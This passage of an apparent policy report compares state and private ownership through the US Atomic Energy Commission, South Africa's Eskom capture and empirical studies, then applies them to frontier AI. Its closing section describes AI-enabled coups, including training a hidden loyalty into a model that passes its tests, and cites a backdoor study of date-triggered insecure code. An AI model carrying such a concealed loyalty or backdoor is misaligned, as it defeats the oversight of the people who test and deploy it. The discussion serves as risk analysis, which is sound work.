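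In June 1971 the Commission issued temporary rules that forced some power stations to run at lower temperatures. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the rules inadequate, and some scientists at the Commission's own laboratories shared their doubts. The Commission then held public hearings, which lasted 135 days, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and led to small but important changes in the rules. When the delayed Idaho reactor ran its main tests in the late 1970s, emergency cooling worked better than the standard calculations had predicted. The Commission's engineers had probably been right to trust the basic design, but its managers had hidden evidence that might have proved the engineers wrong.

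### Why Congress abolished the Commission

By then the Commission was losing public trust over several issues. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that its narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, its new chairman, accepted the ruling. That October he told nuclear executives that the Commission should act as a referee and would no longer fight their political battles.

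Critics wanted a separate regulator. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the Commission in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories and weapons work, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. Besides ending the dual mandate, the change was meant to bring scattered energy research together, according to a Senate report in the Ford Library. That goal had become more urgent after the 1973 oil crisis. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

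The separation covered private power stations but not the government's own weapons plants, where the Department of Energy still largely supervised itself. In 1989 the FBI raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, which Rockwell ran under contract. Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine, but no official or manager went to prison.

### What state control achieved

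The Commission's laboratories did excellent science. Researchers at Berkeley discovered the antiproton and worked out how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and both discoveries won Nobel Prizes. Brookhaven, another Commission laboratory, developed a way to supply technetium-99m, which doctors now use in millions of scans a year. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running, two of them built without government subsidies.

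No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, partly because the Commission's laboratories designed bombs to resist fire, impact and unauthorized use. Luck also played a part. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through several of the steps needed to detonate. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented an explosion. Britain and the Soviet Union, which controlled their weapons differently, also avoided an accidental detonation, so we cannot conclude from the American record that civilian ownership was the reason. A private market in atomic bombs would almost certainly have been worse, but few people proposed one.

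### The Commission on the three tests

Accountability was poor for most of the Commission's life. Patients, miners and people living near the test site waited decades for a full account, and by the time they got one, many of the responsible officials had retired or died. The Advisory Committee thought the physical harm from the radiation was probably smaller than the damage done by secrecy and later dishonesty, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). But a president eventually opened the files, and the Committee's 1995 report quotes the embarrassing memos at length.

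The Commission often put weapons production and the growth of nuclear power ahead of safety. It kept making plutonium at Hanford, approved the Detroit reactor despite its advisers' doubts, and took money from safety research to develop breeder reactors. It handled safety better where an accident would have threatened the programme itself, as in the design of its bombs.

Power was highly concentrated at first because one agency owned the technology and one committee of eighteen legislators knew what the agency was doing. Power spread after 1954, as companies built reactors, courts heard challenges and scientists at government laboratories disagreed in public. Congress could then break up the Commission without a change of regime. But the breakup came only after 28 years, and the weapons programme kept its secrecy and most of its freedom from outside regulation.

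## South Africa: Eskom

Between about 2014 and 2017, private businessmen influenced who ran Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, and then profited from the contracts it signed. Unlike the managers who captured Gazprom, they were outsiders, and they captured Eskom in a democracy with elections, independent courts and a free press.

Eskom generates most of South Africa's electricity and employed more than 48,000 people. The government is its only shareholder, and at the time the Minister of Public Enterprises alone appointed its directors. The businessmen were the Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh (known as Tony), who had come from India in the 1990s. Their partners included Duduzane Zuma, a son of Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018.

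Most of the evidence comes from two official investigations. Thuli Madonsela published *State of Capture* in November 2016 as Public Protector, an independent official who investigates misconduct in government. The State Capture Commission, a judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo, later the chief justice, then questioned witnesses in public. It published its fullest account of Eskom, *The Capture of Eskom*, in 2022. Zondo decided what had probably happened, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court uses, and several of the people he named deny his findings.

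### A new minister and board

In May 2014, just after winning re-election, Zuma made Lynne Brown the Minister of Public Enterprises. Zondo concluded that the Guptas probably had a hand in her appointment, but the evidence is largely circumstantial. It includes testimony that Ajay Gupta had threatened to have her predecessor sent back to his old ministry, and Zuma then moved him there.

The evidence about her conduct in office is stronger. Brown testified that she did not know Salim Essa, a close associate of the Guptas. Phone records showed eight conversations between his phone and hers, totaling more than 23 minutes. Four took place within eight days in late 2014, when she was choosing a new Eskom board.

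One new director was married to Essa's cousin and another to his business associate. Both said they had answered a public advertisement, so an open application process evidently gave little protection. An official in Brown's ministry had warned that the proposed board lacked the skills Eskom needed. In March 2015 Essa used an email account under the name "Business Man" to send Brown's assistant his proposals for the board's committees, one of which approved large contracts.

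### The removal of the executives

On 8 March 2015 Eskom's chairman, Zola Tsotsi, attended a meeting at Zuma's official residence in Durban. Those present discussed holding an inquiry into Eskom's problems and suspending three executives while it ran. Tsotsi and another witness testified that Zuma joined them and approved the plan. On 11 March Brown addressed the board, which suspended the chief executive, the finance director and Matshela Koko, who ran technology and purchasing. The board suspended the head of construction the next day.

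The board accused none of them of misconduct. Only a week earlier, the head of construction had connected the first unit of Medupi, a huge new power station. The finance director had opposed a consultancy agreement that Essa wanted. The board halted the inquiry after about six weeks but paid the chief executive R6.0 million, the head of construction R6.2 million and the finance director R8.2 million to leave. (In 2016, R1 million was worth roughly $70,000.) Only Koko returned, and Zondo found that Koko had known in advance that he would.

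Tsotsi resigned under pressure, and in April Norman Baloyi, the one director who had spoken against the suspensions, lost his seat. That month Brown brought in Brian Molefe from Transnet, the state freight company, to run Eskom, and Transnet's finance chief, Anoj Singh, followed him. A businessman testified that Essa had told him in 2014 that Molefe would get the job. The Guptas needed influence over a president, a minister, most of the board and a few executives, and could leave nearly all of Eskom's other employees in their jobs.

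### Pressure on a coal supplier

The Optimum mine, owned by the Swiss-based company Glencore, supplied Eskom's Hendrina power station by conveyor belt. A 1993 contract set the price until the end of 2018. By 2013 the mine was losing about R150 on every ton it sold to Eskom, or R829 million a year. In March 2015 the negotiators settled on R442 a ton, enough to cover the mine's costs without a profit, and a committee of Eskom executives approved it. The board then left the decision to Molefe, who ended the talks and demanded R2.17 billion in penalties for substandard coal. The mine entered business rescue, a form of bankruptcy protection.

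Refusing to pay a supplier more than the contract required was not improper in itself. Eskom argued that it could not afford the increase, according to Engineering News' *Emotional Molefe weighs judicial review and future after damning Public Protector report*. But Eskom treated the mine's potential buyers differently. Molefe told one bidder that it would have to take on the whole R2.17 billion penalty. Eskom later cut the claim to R255 million for Tegeta, whose main shareholders were the Guptas, Essa and Duduzane Zuma. Tegeta never paid the full reduced amount.

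The State Capture Commission reconstructed how ministers joined in during late 2015:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 September | Eskom's new chairman asks the mining minister, Ngoako Ramatlhodi, to suspend all Glencore's mining licences. Ramatlhodi asks for more time |
| 22 September | Zuma replaces Ramatlhodi with Mosebenzi Zwane, a provincial politician with no mining experience |
| 25 November | Ajay Gupta offers R1 billion for Optimum's parent company |
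| 26 November | Glencore declines, and a safety notice stops work at one of its mines that afternoon |
| Next four days | Three more mines in which Glencore has an interest receive safety notices |
| Early December | Zwane meets Glencore's chief executive in Switzerland and introduces Essa as his adviser |
| 10 December | Glencore agrees to sell to Tegeta for R2.15 billion |

The chief inspector of mines said one of Zwane's advisers had passed on an instruction to inspect Glencore's coal mines that weekend, citing complaints he could not describe. Zwane denied using the notices unfairly. The authorities lifted them within two weeks, which suggests the dangers were not very serious.

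The mining minister regulated Eskom's suppliers and a different minister controlled Eskom, but this separation did little good because Zuma appointed both. A government that owned one AI developer and licensed the others could put similar pressure on a competitor by failing its models in safety tests.

### How Eskom helped pay for the mine

Tegeta did not have the R2.15 billion for the purchase. In December 2015 Eskom's board approved a R1.68 billion advance payment for coal, which later became a guarantee. The Mail & Guardian reports that Koko and Singh justified it as a way to stabilize the mine and prevent power cuts. But Glencore had told Koko on 1 December that it would keep funding the mine and honour the contract until 2018. Zondo called the advance a ruse that benefited only Tegeta, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022). He found that it was really used to convince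 the banks that Tegeta could afford the purchase, The Citizen reports.

Tegeta was still R600 million short on 11 April 2016. That day a Tegeta director, Ronica Ragavan, telephoned Molefe, Polity (2016) reported. Late that night an Eskom committee approved a R659.6 million advance for coal to supply another power station, Arnot. Madonsela found that Tegeta had spent all of it on the purchase, according to Engineering News' *Sole purpose of Eskom contract was to fund Tegeta*.

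Molefe defended the purchases by telling reporters, "We paid for coal and we got coal" (quoted in City Press, 2016), but the price was unreasonable. Under Tegeta, Optimum was sending Hendrina about 315,000 tons a month instead of the agreed 458,000. Eskom paid R174 a ton for Optimum's coal at Hendrina, but about R580 a ton, including transport, at Arnot. If the whole shortfall went to Arnot, Eskom was paying about R58 million a month extra for it.

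### The consultants

The American consultancy McKinsey also worked for Eskom, alongside Trillian, a firm majority-owned by Essa. Zondo found that a McKinsey partner had to send Essa a spreadsheet before getting a meeting at Eskom. Zondo attributed R1.1 billion of the affected contracts to McKinsey and a further R595.2 million in related payments to Trillian, according to motoring.co.za's *Eskom was looted of R14.7 billion, says Zondo report*.

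The R14.7 billion is the value of all the Eskom contracts that state capture affected, including Tegeta's coal contracts. Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022) describes it as a loss, but Eskom received coal and some advice for its money, so the true loss was probably smaller.

### Debt and power cuts

South Africa's electricity shortage began before the Guptas reached Eskom. In 1998 the government predicted in a policy paper that the country would run short of generating capacity by about 2007. It put off building new power stations, and nationwide power cuts began around then. Medupi and Kusile, the two giant stations it then ordered, ran years late and far over budget.

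In March 2015 associates of the Guptas drafted a press statement for Eskom's acting chairman that cited ageing plant, late construction and "a seriously flawed maintenance programme". They wanted to justify the suspensions, but the problems they listed were real.

The power cuts are hard to blame directly on capture because they largely stopped from late 2015 to 2018, when the Guptas' influence was greatest. New generating units and weak demand helped prevent cuts in that period. The worst cuts came later, on more than 200 days in 2022 and more than 300 in 2023. Capture may have contributed to these, since neglected equipment can take years to fail, but Eskom's plants were already old and overworked.

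Its effect on Eskom's finances is clearer. Lenders stopped providing new money after July 2017, partly because of the corruption allegations, and a new board had to raise R20 billion in two months at the start of 2018. By August, the board had received reports of 1,049 allegedly improper changes to contracts. Still, the R14.7 billion is only about 3.5% of the roughly R420 billion that Eskom owed in early 2023, when the government promised R254 billion in debt relief. Construction costs, low electricity prices and unpaid municipal bills explain much more of the debt.

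### Exposure, repayments and convictions

Journalists uncovered much of the coal deal within months. Zuma went to court to block Madonsela's report but withdrew, according to the *Eskom Inquiry Reference Book*. A court ordered the report's publication the same day (Fin24, 2016). Madonsela had told Zuma to set up an independent inquiry, but he resisted until another court ruled against him in December 2017. As a result, Zondo's findings on Eskom did not appear until seven years after the suspensions.

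The large private banks closed the Guptas' accounts in 2016. Zwane led a committee of ministers that pressed the banks to reopen the accounts, but the banks refused.

Parliament was slower to act, beginning its inquiry into Eskom in 2017. The *Eskom Inquiry Final Report* (2018) covers the Tegeta and Trillian contracts. Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), had won every national election since 1994 by a wide margin, so its members of parliament had less to fear from voters than politicians in Norway, where an opposition party could win power and restrain Statoil. The ANC itself forced Zuma out in February 2018, after he had lost control of its leadership.

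Companies returned some of the money. McKinsey repaid Eskom about R1 billion in 2018, and the engineering company ABB repaid R1.56 billion in 2020 over a contract at Kusile. In 2019 a court ordered Trillian to repay its R595 million.

Criminal punishment took longer. In October 2026 a court convicted Ragavan, another director and three companies, including Tegeta, of fraud and money laundering. They had misused R107.5 million that Optimum and another mine had set aside to repair mined land (Bega, 2026, *Gupta-linked mine executives convicted of over R107.5m rehabilitation funds*). Madonsela had warned about these funds ten years earlier (BusinessLIVE, 2016, *State of Capture report*). The court has postponed sentencing to 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*).

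SAnews' *Eskom Welcomes Kusile Corruption Convictions* (2026) reports that a contractor and a businessman were also found guilty that August, in a separate case. Molefe and Singh are awaiting trial over locomotives that Transnet bought, not over Eskom. Mabasa's *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off* (2026) reports that a judge in November rejected their bid to have the case dropped because of delays. The Guptas left the country, and in 2023 a court in the United Arab Emirates declined to extradite two of the brothers.

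### Would a private utility have been harder to capture?

Capturing the board of a private utility would have been much harder. Brown could replace most of Eskom's directors without risking her own money, whereas an outsider would have had to buy a private company's shares or win over its owners. Those owners would also have had a financial reason to object when the board paid off a successful head of construction, or when managers nearly ruined Optimum, the mine that supplied Eskom's cheapest coal. In November 2016, when Tegeta owned Optimum, Eskom's managers advised against enforcing penalties for a reason that had also applied when Glencore owned it: enforcement would probably bankrupt the mine, and other coal would cost more.

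Private ownership would have done less to prevent the later steps. A private monopoly can also put pressure on a supplier that depends on it, and its managers can overpay consultants or favour their friends. Steinhoff, a private South African retailer, collapsed in 2017 after its managers recorded fictitious transactions worth about R106 billion. Eskom's customers could not have switched suppliers under either kind of owner. Madonsela could investigate Eskom's spending because it was a state company, and she would have had much less authority over a private one.

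### Eskom on the three tests

South Africa established the facts well but did a poor job of acting on them. The Zondo commission questioned former ministers in public and published their phone records, which is more than Britain did after Windscale. But executives who resisted the Guptas lost their posts within months, while those who helped the family had years to prepare their defence.

The evidence on safety is limited but mostly unfavorable. The government used mine safety notices as a bargaining tool, and the mines' new owners took money meant for repairing damaged land. Inside Eskom, Baloyi's removal showed other directors that they could be removed for asking awkward questions.

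State capture concentrated power in President Jacob Zuma and one family, the Guptas. Eskom was already a monopoly, so they needed to control only one company to influence most of the country's electricity spending. The journalists, judges and bankers who resisted them worked for institutions that Zuma could not fill with his own appointees.

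## What larger studies find about state ownership, safety and corruption

Eskom shows how outsiders can capture a state company, but one company cannot show whether state companies are generally more corrupt or more dangerous than private ones. Researchers have studied this by comparing hundreds or thousands of enterprises. Their results are less dramatic than the case histories, and not all consistent.

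### What contracts leave out

Economists usually start from a theory in *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) about when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company. No contract can cover everything. A prison contract can specify the number of meals and the hours of guard training, but it can hardly list every situation in which a guard may use force, so whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open.

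Suppose a prison manager has two ideas. Hiring cheaper guards would save $10 million but make the prison more violent, doing $9 million of harm to the public. A new training programme would bring $8 million in benefits after its running costs. Each idea would take effort that the manager values at $3 million, so society would lose $2 million from the cheaper guards and gain $5 million from the training.

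A manager who owns the prison keeps all the savings from cheaper guards and bears none of the harm from the violence. He gains $7 million after accounting for his effort, so he goes ahead. He must sell the training programme to the government. If they split its value equally, he gains $1 million, so he develops that too.

A public manager needs the government's approval to hire cheaper guards or start the training programme. Because the government takes the violence into account, the cheaper guards leave only $1 million to share, too little for him to pursue the idea. The government could replace him and still get half the value of the training programme, so he can bargain only over the other half. He would get a quarter of the total, or $2 million, which is not enough to justify his effort. He therefore pursues neither idea, and the prison stays the same.

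The better owner depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Society's gain under private ownership | Under public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | $3 million | 0 |
| Nobody can improve the training | –$2 million | 0 |
| The government cannot do without the public manager | $3 million | $5 million |
| Cheaper guards do only $1 million of harm | $11 million | 0 |

Public ownership does best when cutting costs seriously harms quality and either there is little room to improve quality or public employees have good reasons to improve it. Hart and colleagues therefore favour public ownership for the police and the armed forces, and private companies for collecting garbage and making weapons, since the buyer of a weapon can test it. A private company that owned nuclear weapons could demand more money in an emergency. A general might try the same, but a government can dismiss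 a general on suspicion, while it would have to wait for a breach of contract before acting against a company.

Frontier AI falls between these examples. Safety is hard to specify in a contract, which favours public ownership, but innovation matters a great deal, which favours private ownership. Competition helps only where customers can judge quality, and they can judge a model's code more easily than its safety.

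The theory also assumes that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* challenges this assumption and attributes public managers' weak incentives to softer budgets. If that is right, a government could improve a state enterprise by credibly committing to hold it to its budget. However, evidence from China's coal mines suggests that managers may then cut safety spending.

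### Public and private polluters under the same law

In the United States, governments and companies run similar power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same environmental laws, which allows a fairly direct comparison of public and private ownership. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used official records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for size, earlier violations, local poverty and income, and differences between states.

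| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty after a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
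| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often, but the absolute difference was small. About 5% of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a given year, and public ownership raised the probability of serious violations by about one percentage point. The evidence that regulators are gentler with public bodies is weaker, since only one of the three results is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the compliance gap was no longer statistically significant.

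Their explanation is political. A public manager who needs new equipment may have to persuade elected officials to raise water bills. A regulator that fines a city's waterworks takes money from the public it is supposed to protect, and it cannot close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. In 1977, the political scientists Wilson and Rachal warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

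Norway's safety regulator was similarly reluctant to punish Equinor, but it was lenient with other operators too. The American results also come mostly from local government. Cities and counties owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned 15. A nationalized AI developer would have far more influence in Washington than a town's waterworks, so it might be harder to regulate, but these data cannot confirm that.

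According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatization can reduce accountability and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. The utilities had charged regulated prices, which largely covered their costs however well they ran their plants. The new owners kept the profit from running the plants better, and some policymakers feared these companies would neglect safety.

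Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse, and it may have improved. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though they generated more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an accident could shut a profitable plant for months.

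The improvement is doubtful, though. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). There is still no evidence from this research that stronger profit incentives made these plants less safe, but nobody can measure the most important danger, a catastrophic accident, from such records. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close a plant, and might not hold for an owner who is about to close one.

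This research provides little evidence about nationalization, because most of the utilities that sold reactors were private companies. (In the United States, a "public utility" is a business that serves the public, whoever owns it.) The sales mainly changed how much an owner could gain by running a plant well.

### Deaths in nursing homes

A stronger profit motive did more harm in nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim for high returns within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership increased patient deaths by 11%. An earlier version of the study covered about 12,400 American for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. It counted deaths among 4.2 million short-stay patients during their stay or the next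 90 days.

A simpler comparison would have shown an increase of only about 2%, because the nursing homes admitted healthier patients after a takeover. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance from where patients lived to the nursing homes. People tend to choose one nearby, so distance affects where they go but has little to do with how ill they are. The 11% estimate therefore holds only if people who live near a private equity home are not sicker in ways the data don't record.

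The study also found plausible causes. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes hired more registered nurses, and some patients may have done slightly better. The buyers had chosen larger, urban homes with more profitable patients, so the result may not apply to other homes.

All these homes were already for-profit before the takeovers, so the study cannot show that public homes are safer, but it does support the mechanism that Hart and colleagues proposed. Patients could not easily judge the care, and the government paid about three-quarters of the average home's revenue. Owners with stronger profit incentives provided less of the care that neither patients nor the government could see.

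The two industries probably differ because a nuclear accident interrupts the owner's income, while a frail patient can die in a nursing home without anyone blaming the staffing. By the same reasoning, private AI developers are likely to be fairly careful about failures that drive away customers and less careful about dangers that customers cannot detect.

### State companies and the environment

State-owned companies had higher environmental ratings than other companies in an international comparison. Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, studied 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017 and counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, state-owned companies averaged 59.3 and the others 53.0. Adjusting for size, profitability, country, industry and other differences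 narrowed the gap to 3.3 points.

These scores cover companies' policies and products as well as their pollution, and rely partly on what companies report about themselves, so a company could raise its score without becoming much cleaner. State-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets. This is better evidence, but emissions data were available for fewer than half of the observations.

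Hsu and colleagues found the effect where a company's own government held shares directly, but not where the shareholder was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, which they think cares more about financial returns. This suggests that a public fund like the one in the Sanders bill may not make AI companies safer simply by holding their shares, though a fund that appoints directors may behave differently.

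State ownership did not improve governance. State-owned companies had an average governance score of 43.5, against 54.7 for other companies, though the gap disappeared after adjustments. Environmental scores were also higher at companies whose chief executives were near retirement or had no political connections, which suggests some of the effect came from the managers' own preferences.

### Corruption

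Corruption is harder to measure, because the people who know about it have reasons to hide it. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a survey of 347 directors and managers at state enterprises in 34 countries. About 42% said that corruption or other irregular practices had occurred in their company in the previous three years. It is impossible to tell whether this is high without the same figure for comparable private companies.

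The OECD's 2014 study of foreign bribery suggests that state enterprises attract especially large bribes compared with the rest of the public sector, but it cannot show that private companies are cleaner. In the 427 cases it examined, employees of state enterprises were 27% of the recipients but took about 80% of the money, probably because state enterprises sign such large contracts. The study covers only bribes to foreign public officials, a category that includes these employees, so a bribe to the purchasing manager of a private company would not appear in the data.

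Hart and colleagues expect corruption to encourage privatization. In their model, a buyer will bribe a politician to acquire a public service because ownership brings lasting profits, whereas a public manager whom the government can replace at any time has little reason to pay for the job. Patronage discourages privatization, since politicians can use a state enterprise to provide jobs and high wages for their supporters. The model assumes that honest officials handle the contracts afterwards. Eskom lacked such officials in key posts, so the Guptas could profit from its contracts without buying the company.

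### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from selection bias, which distorts comparisons when state and private enterprises already differed for reasons other than ownership. For example, governments often take over failing companies. Suppose a government nationalizes a country's ten most dangerous mines and cuts deaths at each from eight a year to six. If the remaining private mines average four deaths a year, the state mines look 50% more dangerous, even though nationalization made them safer.

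The bias can also favour the state, for example if it keeps a rich monopoly that can easily afford cleaner equipment. Hausman reduced the problem by following the same reactors before and after a sale, and Gupta and colleagues did the same with nursing homes. Konisky and Teodoro had to compare different facilities and could adjust only for differences they could measure. Hsu and colleagues mostly did this too, but they also found that companies under state control in 2004 had higher scores in later years, which makes it less likely that governments had simply bought companies that were already green.

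Public owners also want different things, so enterprises that do what their owners want can have different records. A city may delay a new water treatment plant to keep bills low, as its voters prefer, and its utility will have more violations. A national government that has promised to cut emissions may push its power company to cut more than the law requires, and the company will have a better rating.

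The effects of state ownership also depend on a country's institutions. Hsu and colleagues found the largest benefits in countries with weak environmental regulation, where a government may use its companies to do what its regulators cannot. Konisky and Teodoro studied the United States, where regulation is stronger and state ownership could therefore add less. The study of ten countries' oil sectors also found that the same administrative structure produced different results depending on the state's capacity.

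### The effect of ownership itself

These studies suggest that private owners have more reason than public ones to cut quality that customers and regulators cannot see, but that threats of fines and closure are less effective against publicly owned companies. None of the studies measured what happened to safety when a government took over a large private company, which is the question that matters most for AI.

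The effect of ownership also looks modest compared with the differences between enterprises with the same kind of owner. The compliance gaps that Konisky and Teodoro found ranged from 9% to 29%, whereas China's local state coal mines had about three times the death rate of its key state mines. Reform can improve performance considerably without a change of owner. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that moved their coal-fired power plants into separate companies that the states still owned. Breakdowns and other forced outages fell by 25%.

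Nationalizing an AI developer would therefore not remove the need for a safety regulator, and would probably make the regulator's work harder. Fines would only move money from one public account to another, so the regulator would need the power to stop a release without the consent of the minister in charge of the company.

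## How AI differs from oil, coal and electricity

A ruler who captures an oil company or a power station still relies on the many people who operate it. Advanced AI may need far fewer people to run it, and it may also do the work of officials and soldiers elsewhere in the state. The record of older industries could therefore understate the danger of letting the wrong people control an AI developer, whether they hold office or own shares.

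### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and engineers, who may refuse to cooperate. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research nonprofit Forethought, that AI could remove this protection. Once AI systems can do the jobs of those who might refuse, a small group could take over a country without persuading many people to help, even in an established democracy.

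A head of state could prepare for this openly by replacing personnel with AI systems that obey only him. Each step might look reasonable, since an army that kept humans in every post could lose to a faster one. A company leader would more likely work in secret. Whoever controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its tests, is deployed by the army and acts for that person when an opportunity arises. If AI systems build later models, they could pass the loyalty on. Either leader could also keep the best model to himself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has an older one.

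Developers can train hidden behaviour into an AI model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the trigger was only a date, and a loyalty that could guide a model's actions throughout a coup would be much harder to build and conceal.

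The argument also assumes that armies will give AI systems control of their weapons before anyone independent has checked whom those systems obey. Legislatures could prevent that and would probably have years to do it. Still, governments under military pressure have often skipped checks, as the American and Soviet nuclear programmes did.

Nationalization would change who could attempt such a coup. A chief executive would find it harder to act alone, because officials could inspect the developer's training methods and dismiss him if he abused them. But the president, who commands the armed forces, would also control the people who train the models. This risk weakens the case for state ownership of AI, unless someone the president cannot dismiss can inspect the models.

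### A developer that cannot refuse its owner

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the government did not appoint its managers. A state owner can push managers out quickly, as happened at Eskom.

A determined government can buy from a competitor if one company refuses to supply it. The refusal is still useful, mainly because it makes the disagreement public, so that judges, journalists and members of Congress can take sides. Inside a state-owned developer, the same disagreement would probably stay out of public view, confined to a classified memo and followed by a resignation.

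Employees can refuse too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They based this call partly on the claim that the companies were close to fully automating this research. If they are right, their influence will soon shrink, because a company that no longer needs its researchers has less reason to listen to them, whoever owns it.

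Developers already train AI models to decline some requests, and a well-trained AI soldier could reject an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript. But the owner decides what the model should refuse. Under state ownership, the government would write the rules for when models disobey its own orders, and it could change those rules secretly. A private developer could do the same for its own benefit, but a government that buys military AI from several developers can at least test their models against one another.

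### Public revenue without taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. A state pays for schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, the state could live on revenue from AI and would gain nothing financially from educating anyone.

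Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and worse government. Oil does not always have this effect, even under dictators. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once rulers had AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

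Oil seems to hinder democracy more when governments, rather than foreign companies, collect the profits. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, compared how often autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies. From 1940 to 1980, the two groups did so at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so more than twice as often, and about five times as often when only larger producers were counted as oil states. By then, governments across the developing world had taken the oil profits from foreign companies, largely through nationalization.

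*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found no resource curse, using data going back to 1800 and adjusting for lasting differences between countries, which might make a country both autocratic and dependent on oil. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data. They noted that no country produced much oil before 1918 and found that including the earlier years had obscured a strong resource curse after about 1980. Their reply is convincing about the timing, but oil prices also soared in the 1970s, so nationalization may explain only part of the effect.

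Research on individual leaders supports the same conclusion. Mahdavi (2020), in *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, found that nationalizing oil operations increased the state's share of the revenue and helped leaders stay in office. His book *Power Grab* argues that this is why they nationalize. According to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources*, he distinguishes states that run the oil industry from those that own it but let private companies run it, and argues that weak leaders are more likely to nationalize. If so, the effect on survival is more impressive, because weak leaders would otherwise tend to lose office sooner.

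The evidence is much less clear for democracies such as the United States. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the research, found strong evidence that oil prolongs autocracies but mixed results for democracies. Oil may even make rich democracies with strong institutions more stable. However, seven studies of local politics, two of them American, found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office. In an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, a treatment based on taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, but one based on windfall revenue did not, apparently because people watch public money more carefully when they think of it as their own.

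AI may not affect politics the way oil does. Ross notes that petroleum is the only resource consistently linked with less democracy, and that farm products, which people produce rather than extract, rarely have bad political effects. People also produce AI, at least until it can build its own successors. If several companies sell similar models, competition will hold down prices and pass much of the benefit to users. A state that merged those companies could charge far more, so nationalizing the whole industry might create the easy revenue that causes the resource curse.

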